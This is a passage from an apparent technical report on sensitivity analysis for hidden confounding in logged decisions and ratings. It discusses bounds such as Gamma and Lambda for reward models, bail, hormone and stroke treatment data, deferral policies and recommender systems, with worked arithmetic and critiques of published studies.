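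The calculation assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, liking the answer is independent of being inclined to act. Hidden context can easily break this assumption. Suppose that half of the people who see a piece of code are developers, of whom 80% like it and 80% are inclined to act, and that among the others 40% like it and 10% are inclined to act (own example). Overall, 60% like it, 45% are inclined to act, and 34% do both and so copy it. Even an analyst who knew the 45% figure would divide 34 by 45 and conclude that 76% liked it.

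The analyst wouldn't normally know that figure either. The copy rate would also be 34% if 34% of users liked the answer and all of them copied it, or if 68% liked it and half of those copied it. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of the explanations are correct, but data on copying alone can't show that they are correct (own argument). Their experiments simulated the copying from existing ratings, so they don't test what happens when a user's private circumstances affect both the rating and the copying.

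In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to separate the qualities people really value from irrelevant ones such as length. They assume that both kinds are hidden factors that generated the observed text. This assumption works for a bias towards long answers, because length is part of the text. It doesn't help when a rater has opened a cited page and found that it didn't support the answer, because neither answer contains that information.

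As of December 2026, repeated searches had found no published analysis that puts a Γ-type bound on a language-model reward model, although researchers have applied such bounds to recommendation data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes even ordinary statistical uncertainty about learned rewards as a largely open problem. The nearest use of sensitivity analysis, in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), concerns a language model's own choices. It reports E-values for cues, such as the order of the items, that sway a model when it compares two items. For one small model, order had an E-value of 3.28, while the items' popularity and how often they occur together had values of roughly 1.1 to 1.6. These values describe how the model judges and don't show whether human ratings taught it the right thing. The Λ bound has not yet been tried on real ratings.

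## Judging how strong the hidden influence could be

Nobody can tell from the log how large Γ or Λ has to be, so someone has to argue for a value. It is easiest to first compute the value at which the conclusion would change, and then ask whether hidden context could have been that strong. If a conclusion holds up to Γ = 6, it doesn't matter whether the true value is 2 or 3.

People who know the work can judge a value of Γ only if they understand what it means. For an action that people take half the time, Γ = 2 means that private knowledge could move the probability to anywhere between 33% and 67%. For one they take 10% of the time, the range is 5% to 18% (own arithmetic). A doctor can say whether such a range sounds right for a colleague who has just examined the patient.

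Published studies often skip this argument. One of the four studies that Xiang and colleagues collected reported an E-value of 1.83 for the association between living with a smoker and lung disease, and judged it not very plausible that confounding could cancel the association. The back-pain study described earlier had a similar E-value but called its results moderately robust. For both values, all four language models answered that confounding could "possibly" explain the result. The E-values alone can't justify different verdicts, though background knowledge about lungs and backs might. The models also proposed plausible missing confounders for every study, which is an easy way to start a list of what to look for.

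The evidence comes from the recorded variables, tests of what experts know, trials, and experiments on raters. All of it is better at showing that a proposed value is too small than that it is large enough.

### Dropping a recorded variable

An analyst can pretend that a recorded variable was hidden and measure how much it mattered. Let x be everything on record and x₋ⱼ the same record without variable j. The Γ that the analyst would have needed if j had been missing is the largest value, over all cases, of

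odds(A = 1 | x) / odds(A = 1 | x₋ⱼ)

or of its inverse. This is Tan's definition with j in the place of the hidden context.

Suppose doctors treat 60% of younger patients and 40% of older ones, and the two groups are equally large (own example). If age is recorded, the odds of treatment are 1.5 for the young and 0.67 for the old. If it isn't, the odds are 1 for everyone, so age has a Γ of 1.5. If the tipping point is 2, a hidden factor would have to influence the doctors more than age did to change the conclusion.

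That is less reassuring than it sounds, because Γ covers everything hidden at once. Two unrelated facts that each multiply or divide the odds by 1.5 can together move them by a factor of 2.25, which is past the tipping point. The patient's frailty and the family's wishes might be two such facts.

The measurement has three problems. Recorded variables can stand in for one another, so dropping age changes little if the record also includes the patient's retirement date. Dropping whole groups of related variables is better. The largest ratio is also sensitive to errors in the fitted probabilities, especially for rare actions, but replacing it with, say, the 95th percentile gives a value that some cases exceed. Finally, a variable such as the day of the week may affect the choice but not the outcome, and its Γ then overstates the threat.

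For a course of treatment with many decisions, the comparison should use the odds of the whole sequence of actions, because small influences multiply.

### A worked case: approval on Reddit

Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Language of Approval*, used 11 million posts from 100 Reddit communities to study which features of a post's wording earn approval. They controlled for the poster's history, the community and the time of posting. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of a post's sentences that were questions cut the odds of a high score by 29%.

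To test how fragile the effect was, they added simulated confounders to the model and strengthened them until the effect disappeared. They measured strength by partial R², the share of the remaining variation that a variable explains after the model has accounted for the other variables. The strongest recorded confounder they report, the average score of the author's earlier posts, had a partial R² of 12%.

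| Feature of the post | Change in odds of a high score | Partial R² needed to remove the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Framed to start a discussion | +43% | 16% |
| Easy to read | +40% | 15% |
| Many questions | −29% | 13% |
| Toxic | −5% | 2% |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that a confounder strong enough to remove the first three effects is implausible. They give the threshold as 15% in the main text, but it is 13% for questions, barely above the 12% for the strongest recorded variable.

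The comparison has problems besides the narrow margin. The threshold applies to all the missing factors combined, while the 12% is for one variable. Two unrelated hidden factors that each explained 7% would be enough to reach the threshold. The recorded variables also overlap, because authors with old accounts have had time to learn what scores well, and each variable's partial R² excludes what it explains jointly with the others.

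The threshold also assumes that the confounder is equally strongly related to the wording and to the score. In a linear regression, the bias depends on

R²_Y · R²_A / (1 − R²_A),

where R²_A is the partial R² with the feature of interest and R²_Y is the partial R² with the outcome. A confounder that explained 30% of the variation in scores would therefore need to explain only about 6% of the variation in questions to do as much damage as one that explained 13% of each (own arithmetic; Goyal and colleagues' model is logistic, so the figures are approximate).

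Images and videos are an obvious candidate for a hidden influence. The analysis covers only text, and Goyal and colleagues write that images and videos probably play a substantial role in approval. They probably affect the wording too, since somebody who posts a finished drawing has less reason to ask a question than somebody who posts a photo of a broken computer. The recorded variables describe authors and timing, and none of them resembles the content of an image or video.

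They also split the data into two periods and found similar effects in both, with a correlation of 0.76. This is good evidence that the patterns are not a fluke of one month, but images would have distorted both periods in the same way.

The comparison is more convincing when a finding fails it than when one passes. A hidden confounder with a partial R² of 2% would eliminate the toxicity effect, and all four recorded confounders with reported figures exceed that, so the effect is too fragile to rely on without better data.

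### Do recorded variables say anything about unrecorded ones?

Goyal and colleagues argue that the factors they left out, such as the author's mood or expertise, are unlikely to have a stronger influence than the ones they included. The general argument for this view is that people record what they think matters. Hospital charts include blood pressure because doctors act on it, so whatever is missing from the charts should usually matter less.

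In *Hidden yet quantifiable*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) take the opposite view, pointing out that the calibrated strength can differ from the true strength by any amount and that no theorem connects the two, even with unlimited data. In the earlier example of a skilled expert, none of the recorded variables predicted the expert's choices, so dropping them would suggest a Γ of 1 when the correct value was 19.

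The sceptics are right as a matter of logic, and the hopeful side needs an assumption about how variables came to be recorded. Even assuming that every factor that influenced the choice was equally likely to be recorded gives only weak protection against a strong hidden factor. With four recorded factors and one hidden one, the chance that the hidden factor is the strongest is 1 in 5. With four recorded and four hidden, the chance that one of the hidden factors is the strongest is 1 in 2 (own arithmetic).

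If the designers of the log deliberately recorded the strongest influences, the odds are better than that. This may be true of a medical study whose designers asked doctors what they consider, but it is rarely true of demonstrations. Their logs contain whatever the cameras and software happened to capture, and developers often want a human demonstrator because of skills that are hard to write down.

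The recorded variables still provide a useful minimum for Γ. If age alone changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, an analyst who proposes a Γ of 1.2 for all the unrecorded variables together should have to explain why. But a tipping point above this benchmark does little to show that the conclusion would survive hidden influence.

### Testing whether experts know something extra

If a log contains outcomes, an analyst can sometimes detect hidden context directly. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, test whether

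Y ⊥ A | X,

meaning that among cases with the same record X, the expert's decision A contains no information about the outcome Y. They pair cases that look identical on record and randomly swap the two decisions within each pair. If the expert used nothing beyond the record, the swapped decisions should fit the outcomes about as well as the real ones.

Alur and colleagues applied this to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors commonly assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as pulse and haemoglobin. The score leaves out other facts, including whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about. The researchers treated the decision to admit a patient as a forecast that the patient would have an urgent procedure, die within 30 days, or return to hospital after being sent home.

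Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical scores on all nine facts, swapping the decisions made the forecasts worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. The swap made no difference in the other 956 because the patients had the same decision or the same outcome. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine facts, the swap would have been equally likely to worsen or improve the forecasts in each of the 44 pairs it affected, and a split this lopsided in the doctors' favour would occur less than once in ten billion tries (own arithmetic).

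The doctors' decisions were right 55% of the time, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 was right 79% of the time. But the doctors admitted 86% of patients and so missed almost nobody who needed care, while the rule would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed it. An algorithm's higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that people lacked hidden context.

The counts used in the test also imply a lower limit on Γ (own derivation). If admission did not change the outcome, the ratio 42/2 estimates how much higher the odds of admission were for patients who would have trouble than for patients with the same record who would not. Hidden context must then explain that factor of 21, so Rosenbaum's Γ is at least 21. Two cases can differ by up to the square of Tan's Γ, so Tan's Γ is at least √21, or about 4.6. The estimate is rough because the denominator has only 2 pairs.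 The lower end of a 95% interval for the ratio is about 5.5, which reduces the lower limit on Tan's Γ to about 2.3.

The supposition is the weak point, and Alur and colleagues call it an important limitation. Admitted patients have more opportunities to get an urgent procedure, so admission itself could create some of the association. The hospitals reduced this problem by having a specialist, not the emergency doctor, decide on procedures. The method would fail for a drug, because the decision to prescribe a drug that works would correlate with outcomes even if the doctor knew nothing extra.

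This test suits raters better than doctors, because a rating can't change whether an answer is correct (own argument). One could take answers that are alike in everything the reward model is given, have someone check the facts later, and see whether the raters' original verdicts predicted the results. Answers are rarely identical, so it is more practical to train two models to predict the result of the fact check, one with the verdict as an input and one without it, and compare them on new cases.

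X should contain everything the policy will receive. The hospital test shows that doctors knew more than the nine numbers it included, but a model that reads the whole chart may be missing much less. A negative result may only reflect a small sample. With 100 pairs, the hospital data split 5 to 1, which was not statistically significant.

### Comparing the records with a small trial

A randomised trial measures the effect of an action, at least for the people in it. De Bartolomeis and colleagues use this to work out the minimum amount of confounding the records must contain. They compute the range of possible effects from the records at Γ = 1, then at slightly higher values, and stop at the first Γ whose range is statistically compatible with the trial.

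In the earlier example, action 1 succeeded in 80% of recorded cases and action 0 in 60%. Suppose a trial finds that action 1's advantage is only 5 percentage points. The range of possible effects includes 5 points only if Γ is at least 1.69, so the hidden influence must be at least that strong. If the trial is small, with a margin of error of 10 points either way, the advantage could be as large as 15 points, and the lower limit on Γ drops to 1.19 (own arithmetic, treating the records as exact).

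De Bartolomeis and colleagues tried the method on hormone replacement therapy, using data from the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study. The therapy appeared to protect women against heart disease and stroke in the observational records, but appeared to raise their risk in the trial. Researchers later traced the conflict to how long the women had already been taking hormones. The table compares the tipping point with the lower limit from the trial, for all women and for those who had not used hormones before.

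| Outcome and group | Tipping point | Lower limit on Γ |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, all women | 1.164 | 1.224 |
| Heart disease, new users | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| Stroke, all women | 1.172 | 1.207 |
| Stroke, new users | 1.017 | 1.052 |

In three of the four rows, the lower limit exceeds the tipping point, so the records contain enough confounding to undermine the conclusion drawn from them. The exception is heart disease among new users. De Bartolomeis and colleagues count this as a success, because restricting the data to new users had removed most of the known confounding. But the two numbers in that row differ by less than 1%, and a lower limit can't show that the true Γ is small.

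The lower limit on Γ can be far below the true value. In their simulations with a true Γ of 5, it came close to 5 only when the hidden factor was strongly correlated with the outcome. This is less serious than it seems, because a hidden factor that influences choices but hardly affects outcomes does little harm.

The cases that the trial doesn't cover are more worrying, because trials often exclude the oldest and sickest patients, for whom a doctor's private judgement may matter most. Opposite errors in two groups can also cancel out in the average. A real difference between the trial's patients and other patients can look like confounding.

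The same reasoning gives a lower limit on Λ (own derivation). Suppose a developer has a small random sample of future users compare two answers. If Λ is valid for those users, the odds in their verdicts can't differ from the recorded odds by more than a factor of Λ. In the earlier example, where medical experts made most of the comparisons, the technical answer won 74% of them but would win only 26% among future users. Λ must then be at least 8.1, and its true value was 11.4.

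### Showing raters the missing context

For ratings, a more direct experiment is to show the same pair of answers to two randomly chosen groups of raters, give only one group the extra context, and compare the groups' odds of preferring the first answer.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) came close to this design in *Contextualized Evaluations*. They took vague questions such as "Is coffee good for you?" and had language models write context for them, for instance that the user has high blood pressure. They randomly assigned each human rater to judge answers with or without the context. Language models judged the same material. The table shows the factor by which context changed the odds that one chatbot's answers beat the other's, calculated for this report from the paper's win rates, excluding ties.

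| Chatbots compared | Human raters | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.02 | 1.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 1.02 | 1.60 |

Human verdicts hardly changed, and even the factor of 1.25 comes from fewer than 100 questions and could easily be chance. Malaviya and colleagues also report a much larger reversal among human raters, in favour of GPT-4o. But in that comparison the chatbots had also seen the context and written new answers, so it doesn't isolate the context's effect on raters.

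These figures are averages over many questions, but Λ has to be large enough for every question, so they don't show that Λ is about 1.2. If context moved the preference from 50% to 80% on half of the questions and from 50% to 20% on the other half, the average would stay at 50%, although the odds had changed by a factor of 4 on every question (own example). Human raters agreed with one another 3 to 5 percentage points more often when they saw the context, which is some evidence that shifts canceled out in this way.

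Other studies suggest that context matters a lot for some items and little for most. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) had annotators rate 10,000 online comments again, this time showing them the comment each one replied to. Most scores didn't change, and most of those that did moved toward less toxic. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) had a language model rate the safety of health and financial advice from 1 to 7. When the model also saw a profile of the user, its rating of the same advice stayed at 5 or rose slightly for users in secure circumstances, but fell from 5 to 3 for highly vulnerable ones. An average over all users would have hidden most of that drop, though its size may not carry over to human raters.

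Context can also change which kind of answer raters prefer. For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to compare human and machine translations. When the translators saw whole documents instead of single sentences, their odds of finding the human version more accurate rose by a factor of 1.7 (own arithmetic). *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) reports the same pattern. Translators who saw whole documents were also judging longer texts, so not all of the change is due to context.

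*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu et al., 2026) avoids that problem. Its raters compared chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared, and judged the same pairs with and without a "Sponsored" label. With the label, they preferred the advertisement nearer the end. A reward model trained on judgments from one condition would learn the wrong placement for the other.

Such an experiment has to ensure that raters read the context. *Toxicity Detection* (2020) reports that annotators in early tests ignored the context when it was long, so the study cut it down to the discussion title and the previous comment, and added a question about that comment. It also used separate groups of annotators, so that nobody judged a comment without context after seeing it with context. A third group with irrelevant context would show whether the extra reading alone affects ratings. *Safety is Contextual,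 LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) includes such a check for model judges and finds that irrelevant context makes almost no difference to most of them.

The experiment measures only the effect of context that somebody thought to show, so its result is again a lower limit. It also needs many raters. Detecting a change from 60% to 75% on a single pair of answers, which doubles the odds, takes about 150 raters in each group (own arithmetic, for an 80% chance of detection). Malaviya and colleagues had three per question. A plan that needs fewer raters per pair is to sort the pairs in advance by the kind of context that might matter, such as a cited source or the user's health, and measure the shift within each kind. Λ should then be at least as large as the largest shift that the sample can reliably establish.

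## What the bounds have shown on court, hospital and recommendation data

Researchers have tried these methods on a few kinds of real decisions, mainly about bail, medical treatment and recommendations. The studies differ in how they allowed for hidden context and in whether anyone could check the answer.

### Judges and bail

An American judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees the defendant in court, while an algorithm receives only the file. The records show how released defendants behaved but not how jailed defendants would have behaved. If judges jail people who seem unreliable in person, a model trained on released defendants will underestimate the risk of releasing the jailed ones.

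*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) avoided much of this problem without a Γ. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. The researchers started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, used an algorithm to choose which of them to jail, and compared the result with the decisions of stricter judges. These defendants' behaviour after release was on record, so the researchers didn't have to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved.

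In a wider simulation, the algorithm could also release people whom judges had jailed. It cut crime by about a quarter at the same jailing rate, or cut jailing by about 40% with no more crime. This simulation relied on predictions of what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so context hidden from the algorithm could affect the results.

*Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, Feller and colleagues, 2018) applied a sensitivity analysis to 165,055 nonviolent cases from a large city. Judges released 69% of the defendants without bail and set bail for the rest. Of those released without bail, 15% missed a court date, compared with 9% of those for whom bail was set. The records held 64 facts about each case but left out others, such as the defendant's demeanour.

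The policies in this study released every defendant whose predicted risk was below some threshold. To allow for hidden context, Jung and colleagues gave each defendant an unknown number u that could affect both the judge's decision and the chance of missing court. They assigned rough prior probabilities to the strength of these effects, rather than setting a limit such as Γ, and computed a range that should contain the true result with 95% probability.

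The ranges were narrow for policies close to what judges already did and wide for policies that released nearly everyone or nearly no one. Even allowing for hidden context, some policies released more defendants than the judges did and had a lower overall rate of missed court dates.

A rough calculation with Tan's Γ, ignoring the recorded variables, shows why extreme policies are harder to judge. If everyone were released and there were no hidden confounding, 15% would miss court. At Γ = 2 the figure could be between 12.7% and 19.7%, and with no limit on Γ it could be between about 10% and 41% (own arithmetic).

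Nobody knows what these policies would have achieved, so Jung and colleagues checked their method on synthetic data. They used models of the real cases to simulate judges' decisions and the outcome of each possible decision, then hid most of the recorded variables. The 95% ranges contained the true value whether the analyst saw age alone, age and gender, or age, gender and earlier missed court dates. In an older method, a hidden yes-or-no factor could double or triple the odds of both bail and missing court. That method's ranges often missed the true value and hardly widened when more variables were hidden.

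This is encouraging, but the variables hidden in the test had all been recorded. Since we can't tell from a log how much confounding it contains, the ranges must also get some of their precision from the assumed form of the model (own argument). Jung and colleagues found that the exact priors made little difference, but this doesn't test the assumed form.

Jung and colleagues also argue that a court may not need accurate risk estimates. If a model underestimates everyone's risk by the same factor, a policy of setting bail for the riskiest 10% doesn't change, because the ranking is still right. But hidden context can reverse a ranking. Suppose judges set bail for young men, the riskiest group, and release everyone else. The released young people are then all women, and if the records omit gender, young people as a whole look safer than the old. A model would therefore recommend releasing the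 young men too. Jung and colleagues think such reversals are unlikely to be a serious problem in practice.

#### When the extra information is noise

Judges may also rely heavily on things outside the file that predict nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that a key problem was that judges treated noise as a signal. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most of the overrides were no better than random.

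The correct Γ for such judges could be large. Bounds based on it would then be far too wide, because Γ does not limit how well the same context predicts the outcome. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) uses a different parameter, ρ, the correlation between the hidden influences on the judge's decision and those on the defendant's behaviour. Its example of a hidden influence is how long the defendant has lived in the community. If ρ is 0, there is no hidden confounding, however much the judge relied on information outside the file. An analyst who believes that experts overrate their impressions can express that belief with ρ but not with Γ.

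### Stroke and hormone treatment

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, tested their method on two medical datasets. For a given Γ, the method minimises a new policy's largest possible loss relative to a baseline, such as treating nobody. If it can't find a policy that is sure to improve on the baseline, it keeps the baseline.

The first dataset was the International Stroke Trial, which later studies have used too. Kallus and Zhou took 7,233 patients who had received aspirin, either alone or with a high dose of heparin. Heparin was harmful on average, as measured by their combined score for death, further strokes and other outcomes. To create confounding, they removed the 10% of heparin patients with the worst outcomes and the 10% of aspirin-only patients with the best, which made heparin look better than it was. They trained policies on the altered records and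 evaluated them on randomised patients they had set aside.

At low values of Γ, the method did about as well as ordinary reweighting. As Γ increased, the policies did better than giving everyone aspirin alone. With Γ between about 1.35 and 1.65, the policies kept heparin as an option for 1 to 20% of patients, who tended to have a higher predicted risk of death. Above about 2.5, the method essentially gave everyone aspirin alone. A variant that also capped the total amount of reweighting did worse here, though it had done well in simulations.

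Kallus and Zhou conclude that their method treated exactly the patients who would benefit, but their evidence is thin. They cite a review that found little benefit from heparin and no conclusive trial evidence for the highest-risk patients, so it does not show whether the policy chose correctly.

It is also surprising that a moderate Γ worked, because no finite Γ is correct for this dataset. The altered records contain no heparin patient with an outcome in the worst 10%. Anyone who would have had such an outcome on heparin therefore has zero odds of appearing as a heparin patient, and no finite factor can turn the average odds into zero (own argument). The test shows that the method can help when its assumption is false, but it does not show that the method's guarantee holds in that case.

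Hess and colleagues later tested Kallus and Zhou's method on the same trial, with confounding created through blood pressure. The method again returned quickly to its baseline as Γ rose. This is safe if the baseline is good care, but it means a cautious analyst may learn nothing from the data.

#### A case with real confounding

The second dataset was the Women's Health Initiative, whose observational records had made hormone therapy look safer than its trial did. One suspected cause was that women who chose the therapy also exercised more and ate better. Kallus and Zhou therefore didn't need to add confounding artificially. They trained policies on the records of 48,458 women and evaluated them on 13,594 women from the trial.

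The outcome was partly invented. It combined blood pressure with an assumed benefit for each treated woman, to represent relief from the symptoms of menopause. Kallus and Zhou repeated the analysis with different sizes of benefit, and the results fell into three groups:

- With a small benefit, treatment was almost always a bad idea. Ordinary methods recommended it anyway and did harm. The robust method avoided the harm but couldn't improve on treating nobody.
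- With a moderate benefit, treatment helped some women and hurt others. Ordinary methods still did harm, while the robust method improved on the baseline if Γ was moderate.
- With a large benefit, almost everyone should have received treatment. Ordinary methods did well, and the robust method did worse because it treated too few women.

Where the robust method helped, its policies tended to treat younger women, for whom doctors also think the therapy is safer. But the trial had few younger women, so it is least informative about the patients the policies selected.

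The useful values of Γ were small. Kallus and Zhou dropped the recorded variables one at a time and found that, apart from strong predictors such as age, each changed the odds of treatment by no more than about 20%. They then took policies trained at one Γ and calculated their worst case at others. A policy trained at 1.05 could do harm if the true value was between 1.1 and 1.2, while one trained at 1.14 was safe up to 1.2 and lost little if there was less confounding. This is a practical way to choose Γ, but 1.2 may be too low, since De Bartolomeis and colleagues' lower limits for all women in the same data were slightly higher.

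#### Confounding in the reward

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated treatment policies learned from a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. The policies appeared to do better than the doctors, but the reward used to score them was confounded, an error that some sensitivity analyses don't test for. Correcting only the part of the reward given at the end of treatment more than eliminated the apparent improvement. Another method left 10 to 25% of it, less than 6% of the smallest difference that matters to patients.

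Rhee points out that an E-value doesn't test for this kind of confounding. An analyst should therefore check what the reward measures before calculating how much hidden context would overturn a result. In this case, the records alone were enough to undermine the claim of improvement, though no trial tested what the policies would have achieved.

### Handing a case to a person

Someone with confounded records can combine an algorithm with the people who made the decisions. Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, train a policy for treating cases together with a rule for choosing which cases to leave to a person. People may still see the hidden context in new cases, so leaving a case to them can let the decision use that information.

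In their toy example, action 1 earns 2 points and action 0 earns nothing in half of all cases. In the other half, action 0 earns 1 point and action 1 earns nothing. The person sees which kind of case it is and picks the better action 80% of the time, earning 1.2 points on average. The algorithm cannot tell the two kinds of case apart.

In the log, action 1 earned an average of 1.6 points, because the person mostly chose it when it would score well. Based on an ordinary analysis, the system would replace the person with a policy that always takes action 1, which actually earns 1 point. The correct Γ is 4, at which the policy's worst case is exactly 1 point. The person earns more, at 1.2, so the system leaves the case to the person. With Gao and Yin's bound, any Γ above about 2.7 leads to the same decision (own arithmetic).

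Only the algorithm's value needs a bound here, because the log already shows how well the person does with the hidden context. Comparing the two is therefore less uncertain than comparing two untested policies, but it assumes that future cases will resemble the old ones and that the person will have the same information and skill.

Gao and Yin first tested the method in a simulation with strong confounding, where the correct Γ was about 12. A robust algorithm working alone almost never did better than the simulated people, whatever Γ it used. Dividing the cases between the algorithm and the people did better than the people alone for a range of Γ values around the correct one.

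The next tests used real loan applications and the stroke trial, but simulated the loan officers and doctors. Two of the three decision-makers in each test hardly used hidden context (Γ = 1.1), and the third used it more (Γ = 2.7). The shared system did best when it had the correct Γ values and could choose which person got each case. Setting Γ too high reduced the improvement over the baseline but did not eliminate it. Methods that ignored confounding also did well on the loans, but not consistently on the stroke data.

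The last test used real judgements by five people who had labelled sentences from scientific papers. The algorithm received a numerical summary of each sentence. Gao and Yin turned each label into an imagined action, such as sharing the paper, and assigned rewards according to whether the label was correct. They then created artificial confounding by removing the best 20% of outcomes for one action and the worst 20% for the other. Their methods did best over a wide range of Γ. However, as in Kallus and Zhou's stroke test, no finite Γ is correct, because every outcome beyond a cut-off was removed.

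Whether this approach works depends on how people use their extra information. For most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied, sending the judge more cases would have made decisions worse. A developer should measure how well people do on the cases they would receive, rather than assume that they do better because they see more.

### Recommendations and randomly assigned ratings

Recommendation systems are the closest of these examples to reward models because they learn from ratings and other feedback. They also allow a better check, because some services have asked people to respond to randomly chosen items. Researchers can train a model on ordinary feedback and test it on these responses, since hidden context could not have influenced which items were chosen.

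The main example of hidden context in *Addressing Unmeasured Confounder for Recommendation with Sensitivity Analysis* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is a user's finances, which affect both the items the user sees and how the user responds. The paper uses Tan's Γ, with "the user sees this item" as the action.

Ding and colleagues calculate the range of weights that Γ allows for each rating and train the model on the weights that make its total error largest. A second version subtracts an existing model's errors from the new model's and uses the weights that make this difference largest. They prove that, given enough data and a large enough Γ, the new model is no worse than the existing one if this worst-case difference is negative.

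The table shows the second version's results on random feedback about music, coats and short videos. Each figure is the chance, averaged over users, that the model ranks an item the user liked above one they didn't. The first number is for the existing method, and the second is for that method with the bounds added.

| Existing method | Music | Coats | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 65.4 → 68.1% | 66.1 → 68.2% | 65.9 → 67.5% |
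| Doubly robust | 66.3 → 68.0% | 66.9 → 67.7% | 66.1 → 68.3% |
| AutoDebias | 72.8 → 74.0% | 68.6 → 69.5% | 68.8 → 69.9% |

The gains were between 0.8 and 2.7 percentage points. For videos, they were larger on a score that emphasises the top of the list, where the two versions improved on the existing methods by 9 to 60%. Users liked only about 2% of the randomly assigned videos, so a few changes near the top can shift that score a lot.

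A small amount of random feedback may help more than the bounds. AutoDebias learns its weights from such feedback. The music data had about 2,700 random ratings, compared with more than 300,000 ordinary ones. AutoDebias scored 72.8% without bounds, while the best of the other methods scored 68.1% with them. AutoDebias also fills in missing ratings, so the random feedback may not explain the whole difference.

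Some of the gain from the simpler version may have little to do with hidden confounding. That version multiplies each squared error by a weight and searches for the weights that give the largest total. Squared errors are never negative, so the exact worst case gives every rating its highest permitted weight (own argument). The single-decision bounds were informative because their weights had to average 1, but the simpler version has no such requirement. At Γ = 2, a rating with a 10% chance of appearing simply counts 6.3 times as much as one with a 50% chance, instead of 5 times (own arithmetic). The second version avoids this problem because it uses the difference between two models' errors, which can be negative. It also ranked items better than the simpler version in eight of the nine comparisons.

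Two other experiments suggest that the bounds help with confounding. Ding and colleagues hid between 10% and 80% of the positive ratings in the music data, and the gain was usually largest when they hid the most. They also found that choosing weights at random from the permitted range and adding random noise to the weights both did worse than searching for the worst case, so the gain does not come just from disturbing the weights.

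Choosing Γ also required random feedback. Ding and colleagues set aside 5% of it to tune the settings and left the automatic choice of Γ for future work. A service with only ordinary ratings couldn't copy this procedure, and it couldn't rely on the usual checks to reveal a problem. *Offline recommender system evaluation under unobserved confounding* finds that existing diagnostics can miss hidden confounding when the service has to estimate from its logs how likely each recommendation was.

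#### A separate Γ for each user and item

In *Removing Hidden Confounding in Recommendation*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) object that the method is valid only if the true chance of seeing an item is within a finite distance of the estimated chance. A single Γ for all users must therefore be large enough to cover the worst case, even if most users' records are nearly complete.

Li (2026), in *PUID*, a paper first titled *Robust Personalized Recommendation under Hidden Confounding in MNAR*, gives each combination of user and item its own value. Li measures how much the recorded features reduce uncertainty about whether the user saw the item, then sets

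Γ = α · (reduction from the user's features) + β · (further reduction from the item's features),

where α and β are settings. On three real datasets, the method consistently outperformed earlier ones.

The formula doesn't match Li's reason for it. Li argues that hidden context matters less when the recorded features already predict well what a user sees, but the formula gives a larger Γ in those cases. It fits another assumption in the paper, that hidden features are about as informative as recorded ones of the same kind. The values also need careful scaling, because uncertainty about a yes-or-no event is at most 0.69 in natural units. With α and β both equal to 1, Γ would be below 1 and the lower limit on each weight would exceed the upper one (own arithmetic).

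Li writes that the strength of hidden confounding can be inferred from the observed data alone, but this depends on an untestable link between hidden and recorded features. The method's better predictions may justify using it, but its Γ values shouldn't be treated as measurements of confounding.

### How often did the bounds change the answer?

| Test | Source of confounding | Check on the answer | Effect of allowing for hidden context |
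|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, Jung and colleagues | Real decisions | None | Confirmed that some policies beat the judges |
| Synthetic bail data, Jung and colleagues | Simulated | Exact | Ranges contained the truth |
| Stroke, Kallus and Zhou | Added | Randomised patients | Better policy at moderate Γ, no change from the baseline at high Γ |
| Hormones, Kallus and Zhou | Real decisions | Randomised patients, partly invented outcome | Avoided harm, sometimes improved care, sometimes too cautious |
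| Loans and stroke, Gao and Yin | Simulated | Simulated outcomes | Better results from sharing cases |
| Sentence labels, Gao and Yin | Added | Known labels, invented rewards | Better results from sharing cases |
| Recommendations, Ding and colleagues | Real feedback | Random feedback | Better rankings by 0.8 to 2.7 points |

Researchers simulated or added the confounding in four of these seven tests, as well as in the sepsis and autism studies and Hess and colleagues' stroke test. Only the hormone and recommendation tests had both real confounding and randomised data to check the result against.

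The clearest reversals are in Kallus and Zhou's two medical tests, where allowing for confounding replaced harmful treatment with safer policies. In both tests, the bounds also became too wide to support any change once Γ was high enough. The bail study is the only clear confirmation, and nobody could check it. The recommendation test used the bounds to train a better model, with a modest but consistent benefit, and did not examine whether a conclusion would hold up under confounding.

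These results probably overstate how well the methods work. In every test in the table, the people who designed the method also chose the data and the comparisons. Most of them also tried many values of Γ, knew the correct one from the simulation, or tuned it on random feedback. No analyst in these tests chose Γ from confounded records alone, committed to one policy, and then found in a trial that it improved on what people were already doing.

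## Collecting data that replaces the assumption

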